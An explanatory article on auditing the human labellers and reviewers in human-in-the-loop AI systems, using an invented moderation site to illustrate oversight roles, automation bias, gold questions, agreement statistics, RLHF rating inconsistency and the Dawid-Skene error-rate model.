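# Auditing the People in Human-in-the-Loop AI Systems

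## Who the people in the loop are and what auditing them means

A human-in-the-loop system is an AI system whose training or operation includes human judgments at defined steps. People label the examples a model learns from, rank its answers, or approve and correct its decisions once it is in use. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to three fields. In aviation, the person's job was to prevent harm. In autonomous weapons, the job was to authorise consequential actions. In machine learning, what people did became training data. The three meanings have since merged, and one employee may now do all three jobs.

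Here, "contributor" means anyone whose judgment enters the loop. Auditing contributors means having someone else examine evidence about their judgments against stated criteria. The auditor also examines the organisation, because it chose the contributors, wrote their instructions, set their pace and decided how much each judgment counts.

### An invented moderation system

Suppose a discussion site forbids harassment. To train a model, the site shows each of several thousand old posts to five people, who mark it "harassment" or "not harassment". The majority answer becomes the post's label. The model learns from these labels to give new posts a score between 0 and 1, and any post that scores above 0.8 goes into a queue as a proposed removal. A person reads the post and either approves the removal or overrides it, which leaves the post up.

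Labellers work at the start, making the judgments used to train or evaluate a model. A reviewer works at the end, checking the system's outputs and accepting, changing or rejecting them. When five people label each post, the other four may outvote one labeller's mistake, but if the mistake survives the vote, it enters the model, which can repeat it on posts the labeller never saw. A reviewer decides alone, so nobody can outvote a mistake, but it affects only one post.

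One person can hold both roles, and the framework for human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this. If the site adds the reviewer's decisions to the next round of training data, the reviewer also becomes a labeller. A careless approval then labels the model's output as correct, and the model is trained on that label. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this loop, in which training reinforces poor oversight.

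Labellers also shape chatbots, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. It gives each answer a score r, and a common formula turns the scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B: 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores. If the moderation site trained a language model to write the notices that explain its removals, its labellers might compare pairs of notices. Many such comparisons have no correct answer, so checking the labellers is harder than when they apply a written rule.

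### In, on and over the loop

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes the three usual positions in which the site could place its reviewer. A person in the loop approves each decision, so no post comes down until the reviewer agrees. A person on the loop monitors the system and steps in on exceptions. In this case posts come down at once, and the reviewer watches the stream and restores the ones the model removed by mistake. A person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate results. For example, a head of policy might read monthly removal and appeal figures and then change the 0.8 threshold.

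Each position fails in its own way. People who must approve every case start rubber-stamping when volume is high. People who monitor the system become less vigilant over time. Aggregate review scales well, but by the time a pattern shows in the monthly figures, individual users have already lost their posts. Darapaneni and colleagues propose layering the three by stakes, with individual approval kept for the most serious cases.

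The terms for human oversight roles are not settled. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* of the PDPC, Singapore's data protection regulator, treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as two names for one supervisory role. An auditor who reads "human on the loop" in a policy document therefore has to find out what the person can do.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes people in the loop from people on the loop by their causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default, but the person can prevent, modify or override them. The paper compares the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. A mandatory sign-off is a gate, even if it has become routine, because nothing takes effect without it.

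A small design choice can turn a gate into a switch. Baum and Laux compare two neighbouring steps on an older scale of automation. At the first, the computer acts only if the human approves. At the next, it gives the human a limited time to veto the action, then acts. The scale treats this as one more increment of machine authority, but Baum and Laux see it as a change in the kind of role the human has. Suppose the moderation site carries out any removal that has waited ten minutes for a reviewer. The screen may still show "Approve", but removals no longer need approval, and on a busy night most may go through without anyone having read the post.

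The answer also depends on which decision the auditor is examining. In the original design, the reviewer is a gate for removals. For posts that score below 0.8, the reviewer is neither a gate nor a switch. Those posts never reach the queue, so harassment that the model misses stays up however good the reviewer is.

Labellers fit the scheme less neatly. Baum and Laux confine it to systems in operation, and most labelling happens before that. Within the labelling process, labelling is a gate because the site needs five verdicts before it can assign a label. The site does not need any particular labeller, though, because it can send the post to someone else. It also needs the fifth verdict even when four labellers have already settled the majority and the last vote cannot change the label.

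For the people who correct, timing determines which decisions they can change. Baum and Laux distinguish intervention that can still stop the decision at hand from periodic review, which can only improve later decisions, and from limits that someone sets in advance and revises in light of results. Intervention has to arrive before the output takes effect, so a reviewer who clears a batch of removals each evening, before any post comes down, is still intervening. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, studied a case of periodic review. Eight university tutors read logs of conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. By the time a tutor spotted a bad answer, the student had already read it. The developers used the tutors' feedback to update the assistant only once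 in three months, and the tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference.

Baum and Laux go further and hold that oversight in the strict sense always belongs to the corrective position. In their view, someone who must click "approve" on every case is part of the process, not its overseer. This is partly a matter of definition, and Darapaneni and colleagues list case-by-case approval as a form of oversight. But there is also a practical worry that a reviewer who has to keep the queue moving has a reason not to stop it. Baum and Laux accept that one person must sometimes both approve cases and oversee the process, and they propose that a second, independent person then examine the patterns in that reviewer's decisions.

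### Reliability, validity and automation bias

Reliability covers how consistently a contributor judges the same matter and how often they are right where a right answer exists. Suppose a labeller sees 100 posts twice, a month apart, and gives the same verdict on 95. That consistency is good, but it is worth little if 40 of the posts have an established answer and the labeller matches it on only 22, since flipping a coin would match about 20.

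Validity is whether a judgment measures what it is meant to measure. Suppose the site wants to find harassment, but its instructions ask, "Is this post offensive?" Labellers could answer consistently and agree with one another, but they would still flag swearing between friends and miss a politely worded threat. They would have done their job well, and the fault would lie with whoever wrote the question. An audit that scored only the labellers would miss it.

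Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when available evidence contradicts it. Experiments have found it in several professions. It is easy to confuse with justified agreement. If a model is right about 97 of every 100 posts it proposes to remove, a perfect reviewer approves 97 removals, and a reviewer who approves everything without reading it approves 100. The review is only useful if it catches the three mistakes, but the two approval rates are almost the same, so detecting automation bias in a working reviewer takes deliberate tests.

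A reviewer may also no longer have an independent view to compare with the model's. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form their own judgment and then weigh the system's output from people whose judgment the system has partly formed. They describe an intensive-care clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that the clinician assesses risk the way the system does, even when overruling it. A moderator who has spent two years reading posts with the model's suspect phrases highlighted may be in the same position. Such a reviewer can catch the model's occasional mistakes but will tend to miss the kinds of problems it consistently misses.

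In an audit, trust means relying on a contributor when evidence justifies it. The site relies on a labeller every time it counts that labeller's vote, whether or not it has such evidence. The evidence is specific to a task and becomes outdated. A good record on spam is weak evidence of how well someone labels harassment, and a record from before the site rewrote its rules is weak evidence of how well they apply the current ones.

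### How an audit differs from monitoring

Most organisations that employ labellers or reviewers already monitor them, typically through dashboards of speed, agreement and output. Kusserow (2025), in *Monitoring and Auditing Methods for Effective Compliance*, describes monitoring as continuous and audits as periodic, and says audits should also assess whether the monitoring works. On the moderation site, a team leader might be pleased to see on the dashboard that a reviewer clears 400 posts a day with a 99 per cent approval rate. An auditor would want to know whether a reviewer who wasn't reading the posts could produce the same figures.

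Auditing also differs from monitoring in that it must be independent. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process that weighs evidence objectively against criteria. At the Utah State Board of Education, which does both, internal auditors report directly to the board, while management is responsible for monitoring. This separation matters particularly for reviewers, because the manager who set their quota is badly placed to identify it as the problem.

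An auditor can come from inside the organisation. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the standards body ISO, distinguishes internal audits, audits of an organisation's suppliers, and audits for certification or by a regulator. If the moderation site buys its labels from a contractor, it needs a supplier audit and a contract that lets it see individual labellers' work.

Some of this is ordinary audit practice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that some parts of AI compliance testing, including checks of documentation and cybersecurity, resemble traditional audits. But an auditor can't tell from documents whether a tired reviewer would notice a wrong removal.

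### The questions and the record that answers them

An auditor of the moderation site would want answers to five questions.

- Is each contributor reliable? One labeller may be guessing, or may misread one kind of post.
- Is the work their own? A labeller may be pasting in a chatbot's verdicts, or sharing an account with a cousin.
- Does the combined result represent the judgments that went into it? Aggregation, the rule that turns many judgments into one label, can erase a minority that saw something real. A 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote produce the same label.
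- Does review catch the system's errors?
- Can the reviewer change the outcome? If a manager routinely reinstates the removals that reviewers reject, the review is symbolic oversight: it exists formally and changes nothing.

A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the next. The votes of five careful labellers can still be combined by a bad rule, and a reviewer who is good at spotting errors may lack the authority to act on them.

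An auditor can answer these questions only if the site kept a record at the time. That record needs at least one entry for each judgment, like this one for a proposed removal.

| Field | Example entry | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Reviewer 14, on a personal login | Follow one person's work over time |
| What they saw | The post, two earlier replies, the score of 0.91, one highlighted phrase | Judge whether the evidence on screen was enough to decide on |
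| Which model version | Version 3.2, removal threshold 0.8 | Separate a change in the reviewer from a change in the model |
| When | Opened 10:14:05, decided 10:14:11 | Look for haste, fatigue and implausible speed |
| What they chose | Approved the removal | Compare the choice with the correct answer and with what happened to the post |
| Why | "Threatens a named user" | Check the reason against the post and the rule |

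The same fields apply to a labeller, except that the version of the instructions replaces the model version when no model is involved. The site also has to keep all five votes. If it stores only the majority label, nobody can later assess an individual labeller or test a different way of combining the votes.

*Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, from the trade publication Insurance Thought Leadership, has a similar list for insurers and adds whether errors cluster around particular products, populations or circumstances. Checking for clusters requires information about the cases as well as the reviewers. Gaube and colleagues include the rationale for each decision in their documentation template, expressly for audit. The rationale deserves the least weight of the six fields, because a reviewer can pick "threatens a named user" from a menu without having read the post. The timestamps are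 more likely to reveal that a reviewer didn't read the material, since six seconds is a short time for a post and two replies.

The record of what the reviewer saw is the field most easily lost. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, distinguishes durable record fields from states that exist only while the system runs, which nobody can reconstruct unless the system captured them at the time. On the moderation site, an author may delete the replies that gave a post its meaning, and next month's model will score the same words differently. If the log contained only "approved, 10:14", the auditor would have to guess what the reviewer had approved.

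## Measuring reliability with known answers and repeated questions

An auditor can compare a labeller's judgments with established correct answers (accuracy), with other people's judgments of the same items (reproducibility), or with the labeller's own earlier judgments (stability). The methodologist Klaus Krippendorff used these terms, as *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) explains.

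### Known-answer items

A known-answer item, also called a gold question, is a task with an established correct answer, mixed into ordinary work to test a labeller. To build a set, the moderation site might ask three senior moderators to apply the harassment rule separately to 400 old posts. It would keep the posts on which all three agree and can cite the deciding clause.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set two requirements for questions with known answers. The answer has to be certain, because if careful people would split evenly on an item, a "wrong" answer isn't evidence of carelessness. The item also has to look like the rest of the work, or labellers may treat it differently. Comparisons of chatbot answers have no answer key, so the researchers used a reward model to find pairs in which one answer was clearly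 better. Among the tenth of pairs that the model scored as most certain, the answer it rated higher matched the human choice more than 90% of the time on most of six datasets. Human experts can then remove unsuitable pairs.

But items with certain answers tend to be easy. A labeller may get every crude insult right and still miss politely worded threats, and a test made of crude insults won't reveal it. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers with experience of labelling projects, and two of them stressed that unrepresentative gold labels systematically miss problems. So the site also needs to test labellers on posts that are hard to judge at a glance but have a definite answer under the rule.

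The mix of correct answers in the test matters too. If nine in ten posts are harmless, someone who clicks "harmless" on everything scores 90% on a representative test. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017), a project that asked online workers to check machine-generated statements, took the usual precaution of including some test questions with the answer yes and others with the answer no. An auditor can also calculate accuracy separately for harassing and harmless posts.

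Labellers who recognise a test item can be careful on that item alone. In an experiment with 90 people on the recruitment platform Prolific, Liu and colleagues compared hidden test items with a common survey check, a question that tells people which option to pick. They measured the gap in accuracy on ordinary items between people who passed every check and people who failed at least one. The gap was larger with hidden test items, so passing those was better evidence of careful work.

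Even a file's metadata can reveal the expected answer to a test item. In *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025), researchers retested 26 workers who had behaved suspiciously in earlier studies. They found a systematic pattern and recommended that a file's metadata should not correspond to the expected answer. Using redesigned items, they rejected 38.8% of submissions, and participants whose submissions were accepted passed a second, hidden set of items 97.5% of the time. The redesign also changed the study's result. At one level of video compression that viewers in theory shouldn't notice, the average rating was about −1.9 with the old test items and −0.1 with the new ones, where 0 means no visible difference.

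Recommendations differ on how many test items a labeller should see. *Swift Linked Data Miner* recommends that they make up 10–20% of the work. It describes an entry quiz followed by one test item in every batch, with the whole batch discarded and unpaid if the worker gets that item wrong. This is harsh, since a labeller who is right 90% of the time would lose one batch in ten to ordinary error. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb for cases where test items are the only evidence of quality, which sets their number at the square root of the number of labels the worker provides. For 2,500 posts, that means 50 test items, far fewer than 10–20% of the work.

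A small pool of questions with known answers becomes less useful over time, because workers start to recognise repeated items and flag them. The site has to retire items and add new ones, which experts can write or a program can generate. When the site changes its rules, someone has to recheck every answer in the pool. If careful labellers keep failing the same item, the answer key may be wrong.

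Labellers may also adapt to the test as a whole. Liu and colleagues model a labeller whose bonus depends on passing. If effort were fixed, the uncertainty about who passes would shrink exponentially as the test got longer. But a careful labeller is nearly certain to pass a longer test, so they can ease off until their accuracy is close to the pass mark, where pass and fail are hardest to tell apart. The variance of the result then falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of items. Going from 50 items to 200 cuts the variance by a little more than half.

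### What 42 correct out of 50 can establish

Suppose the site requires 90% accuracy, and a labeller gets 42 of 50 known-answer items right, or 84%. That score does not establish that the labeller falls short, because someone whose long-run accuracy is exactly 90% would still score 42 or lower about 12% of the time.

The Wilson interval gives the range of long-run accuracies that are compatible with a score. Let p be the share correct, n the number of items, and z the number 1.96, which corresponds to 95% confidence. The two ends of the interval are:

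(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.84 and n = 50, the centre is 0.816 and the margin is 0.101, so the interval runs from about 71% to 92%. Since the 90% standard lies inside it, the manager cannot tell from this score whether the labeller meets the standard. The score does rule out coin-flipping, because 50% is far below the lower end. If the labeller got 168 of 200 items right, the same rate, the interval would narrow to between 78% and 88%, and the manager would have evidence that the labeller falls short.

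If 40 labellers all had a true accuracy of exactly 90%, and the site dismissed everyone who scored 42 or less on the smaller test, it would lose about five of them by chance.

The interval accounts only for random variation in which test items were chosen. If the test items are easier than ordinary posts, or the labeller can tell which items are tests, accuracy on the real work could be well below 71%.

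### Agreement beyond chance

When there is no answer key, the site can compare labellers with one another. Statistical methods can estimate each person's accuracy from these comparisons, but the usual first step is to measure their agreement.

Suppose two labellers judge the same 100 posts. Each calls 90 harmless and 10 harassment, and they agree on 90 posts. That sounds good, but two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would also agree often. Both would say "harmless" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the posts and "harassment" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes an expected agreement of 0.82. Cohen's kappa measures how far the labellers got beyond that:

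kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It is this low because the labellers agreed on only a third of the 15 posts that at least one of them flagged as harassment. Both chose "harmless" for 85 posts and "harassment" for 5, and only one of them chose "harassment" for each of the other 10. If each had labelled 50 posts "harassment", the same 90 agreements would have given a kappa of 0.8.

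Krippendorff's alpha is instead 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For these 100 posts, it is about 0.45. Its advantage is that it works with any number of labellers, even when they labelled different items, and can count a 1 against a 5 as a worse disagreement than a 1 against a 2. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses it because people rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale and did not all see the same pairs.

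There is no settled threshold for good agreement. Harvey and colleagues found that labelling teams often aim for high agreement because outsiders expect it, even when the teams themselves doubt that it is the best sign of quality.

Agreement rates also don't show who is wrong. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), for 62% of items, three experienced labellers agreed exactly on whether stigma was present. Agreement fell to 39% in the next round, which included a new labeller. The newcomer saw stigma in 66.7% of items, while the two returning labellers saw it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer probably understood the definition differently, but the returning labellers could have shared a blind spot. Someone has to read the disputed items to find out.

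### Asking the same question again

In a test-retest check, a labeller judges the same item twice, with enough time or other work in between that they are unlikely to remember their first answer. This needs no answer key, but hardly anyone reports doing it. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics reported a retest.

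Preferences can be quite unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, and ten of them judged some of the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 repeat comparisons (68%). They repeated 34 of 46 initially strong preferences (74%) and 17 of 29 initially slight ones (59%). The researchers dropped the slight preferences from their main experiments. That seems reasonable, though the Wilson intervals overlap a lot (60–84% and 41–74%), so the difference could be partly due to chance.

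Ratings were more consistent in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, which showed repeat pairs with the two responses in reverse order. Ratings changed by an average of between 0.21 and 0.33 points on the five-point scale. Reversing the order also helps identify people who favour whichever response comes first.

A changed answer isn't always a lapse, since labellers learn. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) studies this by comparing people's labels for the same texts before and after a long job. Someone who clicks "harmless" every time, without judging the texts, also passes a retest perfectly. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that scores labellers on a weighted mix of agreement with themselves and agreement with others. If the mix uses raw agreement and harassment is rare, even someone who always clicks "harmless"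 can get a respectable score, although their kappa with any colleague would be zero.

A wording check repeats a question in different words. For example, "Is this response helpful?" can be paired with "Does this response assist the user effectively?" Pairing "Is this response accurate?" with "Is this response accurate and complete?" would not work, because the second question adds completeness as a criterion. The cleanest design is to show both versions to the same person some days apart. Showing each version to different people is cheaper, but it mixes differences between the people with differences between the wordings.

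### Inconsistent ratings in two RLHF datasets

Those examples come from Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* that developers should find out whether ratings reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine them. They tested this on two public datasets. The first, PRISM, contains people's ratings of answers from many chatbots. Some of its questions are matters of taste or values, while others have a right answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a question about South Africa's president, where the preferred answer was "Cyril Ramaphosa" and the rejected one "Jacob Zuma". For the second, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people each rate the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot requests from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately chose many borderline requests.

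Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of items with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, and the median PluriHarms rater on 37%.

These rates depend heavily on which pairs the researchers count. With a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, the overall rate rises to about 55%. Some of the "inconsistency" also looks like good judgment. Different chatbot answers to the same prompt may deserve different scores, and the number of inconsistent PRISM pairs fell from 135 to 65 when the researchers required the answers to be identical as well as the prompts. The PluriHarms figure rests on only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them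 one request was supposed to be worse. By the paper's own classification, about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies come from people who correctly rated the worse request higher, by more than 15 points.

A stricter count in the same paper avoids this problem. On the three pairs that made the same request in different words, scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. On the other four pairs, people rated the milder request as more than 15 points worse 7.9% of the time. Together, these make up 78 of 673 cases, or 11.6%. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems. A single researcher still decided which requests were equivalent, and a reader could reasonably find one of the reactor requests somewhat more alarming, but it's hard to see how that could justify a 100-point difference.

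The researchers then looked for the cleanest PRISM cases, in which one person had scored exactly the same answer from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. There were 44. One person had rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers sorted the cases by hand:

- They put 25 down to non-attitudes, where the person had no real preference and answered because the task required it. The "Hello" ratings are in this group.
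- In 14, they thought the person had constructed a preference on the spot. A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one day and evasive another.
- They classed 4 as measurement artefacts, such as scores of 47 and 1 for an answer that merely repeated the prompt.
- The last case they considered a genuine but unsettled view, on a political statement.

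The sample is small and includes only inconsistent ratings, so it can't show how common non-attitudes are overall. The sorting is also partly circular, because the researchers classified all 18 cases of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, and one of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content.

Inconsistent raters were also more lenient. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and mean harm rating was −0.65. If this is right, inconsistent raters pull the combined result towards "harmless" rather than just adding noise that averages out.

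But "inconsistency" has a different meaning here. For each person and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, the researchers divided the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance expected from a random set of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference. PluriHarms mixes mild and severe requests on purpose, so a careful rater who judges each request by its severity could easily end up near 1, while someone who rates everything about self-harm at 95 would look very consistent. The link with leniency may therefore reflect how people judge as much as how steady they are.

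In the paper's headline result, removing the high-inconsistency raters flipped the majority harm judgment for 18.6% of prompts, but the appendix doesn't quite support this figure. It describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped 11. Together these make 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine them. The paper gives no figure for a randomly chosen half, which would also flip some borderline prompts. The choice of raters therefore matters for small panels, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and a flipped label isn't necessarily a better one. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model.

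### Objections and replies

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as the explanation, because the inconsistencies persist among raters who passed attention checks and did well on clear items, and because they vary with content and wording. This answers the claim that a few careless raters are to blame, but it is weaker evidence against the possibility that ordinary raters lose concentration at times, which a handful of attention checks would miss. Either way, screening raters by background won't help, because demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

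The main practical objection to repeating questions is cost. The cheapest version they propose repeats 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. For 10,000 judgments at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They consider 15–20 repeats per person enough to estimate individual consistency, which seems optimistic. If someone matches their earlier answer on 17 of 20 repeats, the 95% Wilson interval for their consistency runs from 64% to 95%. That is precise enough to identify people who answer at random, but not to rank the rest. A full retest one or two weeks later, together with wording checks and interviews, adds at least 50% to the cost, and they reserve it for important datasets.

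Existing methods may not handle these errors adequately, although others would say that the errors average out over many ratings or that a richer statistical model can absorb them. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that runs in one direction, but the evidence for such a bias is the leniency result, which has the weaknesses described above. Ratings with no preference behind them also seem to me to need different treatment from ratings that depend on wording, because no model can recover a preference that never existed.

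The remaining objections are that RLHF may become less important as developers train models on tasks with checkable answers, and that the problem may be too rare to affect finished models. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that both are open questions, but point out that people still decide what counts as safe or acceptable.

### Consistent labellers who measure the wrong thing

These consistency checks don't test validity. If one labeller takes "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, both can be perfectly consistent while measuring different things. To detect this, an auditor has to ask labellers how they reached their judgments, or test whether particular items work differently for different groups.

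The remedy for a bad label depends on its cause. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five causes, shown here with examples from the moderation site.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A labeller skims and reacts to swear words | Give feedback, retrain or remove the labeller |
| Ambiguity | The instructions don't mention insults between friends | Rewrite the instructions |
| Impossibility | The post answers a comment that is now missing | Restore the context or drop the post |
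| Subjectivity | Whether a joke goes too far depends on the labeller's values | Clarify the instructions or change the categories |
| Identity | The site wanted human opinions and a chatbot supplied them | Filter out that contributor |

Only the first and last of these concern the contributor. Yet Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated low agreement as worker error, rejected large amounts of work and refused to pay for it. A "cannot tell" button would help separate impossible items from badly explained ones, and retests can help distinguish consistent differences of opinion from confusion.

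Agreement is a poor standard where people legitimately differ. *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD* (2026) points out that disagreement between labellers often reflects real complexity in a text. In PluriHarms, people with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher harm ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. Personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, compared with 27% for features of the requests. Still, a labeller who has been harassed and consistently rates veiled threats as serious isn't making an error each time the majority disagrees.

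If the moderation site dropped everyone who often dissented, its agreement figures would improve, but its model would learn from a narrower group of people. It would do better to score labellers only on posts that the written rule clearly decides. For other posts, the auditor can check whether a dissenting labeller gives the same verdict a month later, and ask for their reasons.

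## Estimating reliability when no correct answers are available

When a post has no established answer, the moderation site has only the votes. It can still use them to work out who is accurate, because people who work separately and get things right agree with one another.

Suppose Ana is right on 90% of posts, and Ben and Cal are each right on 60%. Ana and Ben agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of posts. Ana and Cal also agree on 58%, and Ben and Cal on 52%. An auditor who knows only these three agreement rates can recover the accuracies. A person's skill is defined as twice their accuracy minus 1, so a coin-flipper scores 0 and a perfect labeller scores 1. If people make their mistakes independently, twice a pair's agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of their skills. The products are 0.16 for Ana and Ben, 0.16 for Ana and Cal,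 and 0.04 for Ben and Cal. Multiplying the two products that involve Ana and dividing by the third cancels Ben's and Cal's skills and leaves the square of Ana's: 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64. Her skill is therefore 0.8, and her accuracy is 90%.

The square root could also be −0.8, which would mean that all three labellers are usually wrong. The votes fit both possibilities equally well, so the auditor has to assume that most labellers do better than chance. The auditor also needs at least three labellers, because two provide only one agreement rate, which is not enough to estimate two unknown skills. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* makes this point about doctors, using three radiologists who examined the same patients independently.

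### Dawid and Skene's model

The standard method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often each observer made errors in patient records when nobody knew the true response. Their model has three parts:

- Each item i has a hidden true label.
- Each possible label t has a base rate π(t), the share of items for which it is the true label.
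- Each labeller j has an error table. The entry C_j(t, k) is the probability that labeller j answers k when the truth is t.

An error table for one of the site's labellers might look like this, with "harmful" as shorthand for harassment.

| True label | Labeller answers "harmful" | Labeller answers "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Harmless | 0.05 | 0.95 |

This person rarely accuses anyone wrongly but misses three in ten harmful posts. A single accuracy figure would hide that.

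The method usually starts with the majority vote as its estimate of the true labels and fills in the tables by counting. It then uses the tables to work out the probable labels, updates the tables from those labels, and keeps alternating between the two steps.

In the first step, it holds the tables fixed and calculates the probability P_i(t) that item i's true label is t. Here y_ij is labeller j's answer on item i, and the products run over everyone who labelled the item:

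P_i(t) = π(t) × ∏_j C_j(t, y_ij) / Σ_s [π(s) × ∏_j C_j(s, y_ij)]

In the second step, it holds those probabilities fixed and recalculates the tables and the base rates. The sums for C_j cover the items that labeller j judged, and N is the number of items:

C_j(t, k) = (sum of P_i(t) over items where j answered k) / (sum of P_i(t) over all j's items)

π(t) = (1/N) × Σ_i P_i(t)

The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. No round makes the observed votes less probable under the model, which is why Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". It can still stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

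Suppose Ana answers "harmful" on a post while Ben and Cal answer "harmless". Their accuracies are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 for both kinds of post, and the two labels are equally common. If the post is harmful, Ana is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is harmless, the same answers have probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that the post is harmful is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.80, even though most of the answers were "harmless". Ana's answer multiplies the odds of "harmful" by 9, and each "harmless" answer from someone with Ben's accuracy divides them by 1.5, so at least six such people would have to disagree with Ana to make "harmless" more likely.

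The base rate matters as much as the votes. If only one post in ten is harmful, the same three votes give a probability of 0.31 that the post is harmful, so it stays up.

In the second step, with the labels equally common, this post counts as 0.8 of a harmful post and 0.2 of a harmless one, so Ben's table gains 0.8 of a miss and 0.2 of a correct "harmless". After several thousand posts, the totals give an estimate of how often he misses harassment, even though nobody told the site which posts were harassment.

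### How well the estimates hold up

Dawid and Skene's method works well when labellers' mistakes are independent. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a simulation in which each item got three, five or seven independent votes. The method recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote. The advantage shrank to 3.0–3.5 points without adversarial labellers, and grew to 8.7–10.8 points when labellers missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms. The researchers generated the votes to be independent, so the simulation couldn't test that assumption.

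Results on real data are more mixed. In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) used six datasets that had both ordinary labellers' votes and known answers, and estimated each labeller's ability with and without the answers. The two estimates were highly correlated on most of the datasets, but estimates became less dependable as the model included more unknowns.

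Their models also account for item difficulty, which Dawid and Skene's does not. In the simplest version, a labeller with ability a has a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)) of labelling an item of difficulty d correctly. This matters if the site sends its hardest posts to its best people. When the original method still finds both answers equally likely for a post, it credits each labeller with half a correct answer and half an error, however they voted. A moderator who gets many such posts will look worse than a colleague who handles spam.

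### Preference comparisons

For pairs of chatbot answers, the hidden quantity is each answer's score r. The usual RLHF formula treats all labellers alike. In their statistical survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues describe a version that gives each labeller a parameter β:

P(labeller j prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β_j × (r(A) − r(B))))

The parameter β measures how closely a labeller's choices follow the shared ranking. If A scores one point higher than B, someone with β = 3 picks A 95% of the time, someone with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and someone with β = 0 picks it 50% of the time. A negative β means the person tends to pick the lower-scoring answer. Going against the ranking on a close comparison lowers β only slightly, because the formula gives both answers almost the same probability when their scores are nearly equal.

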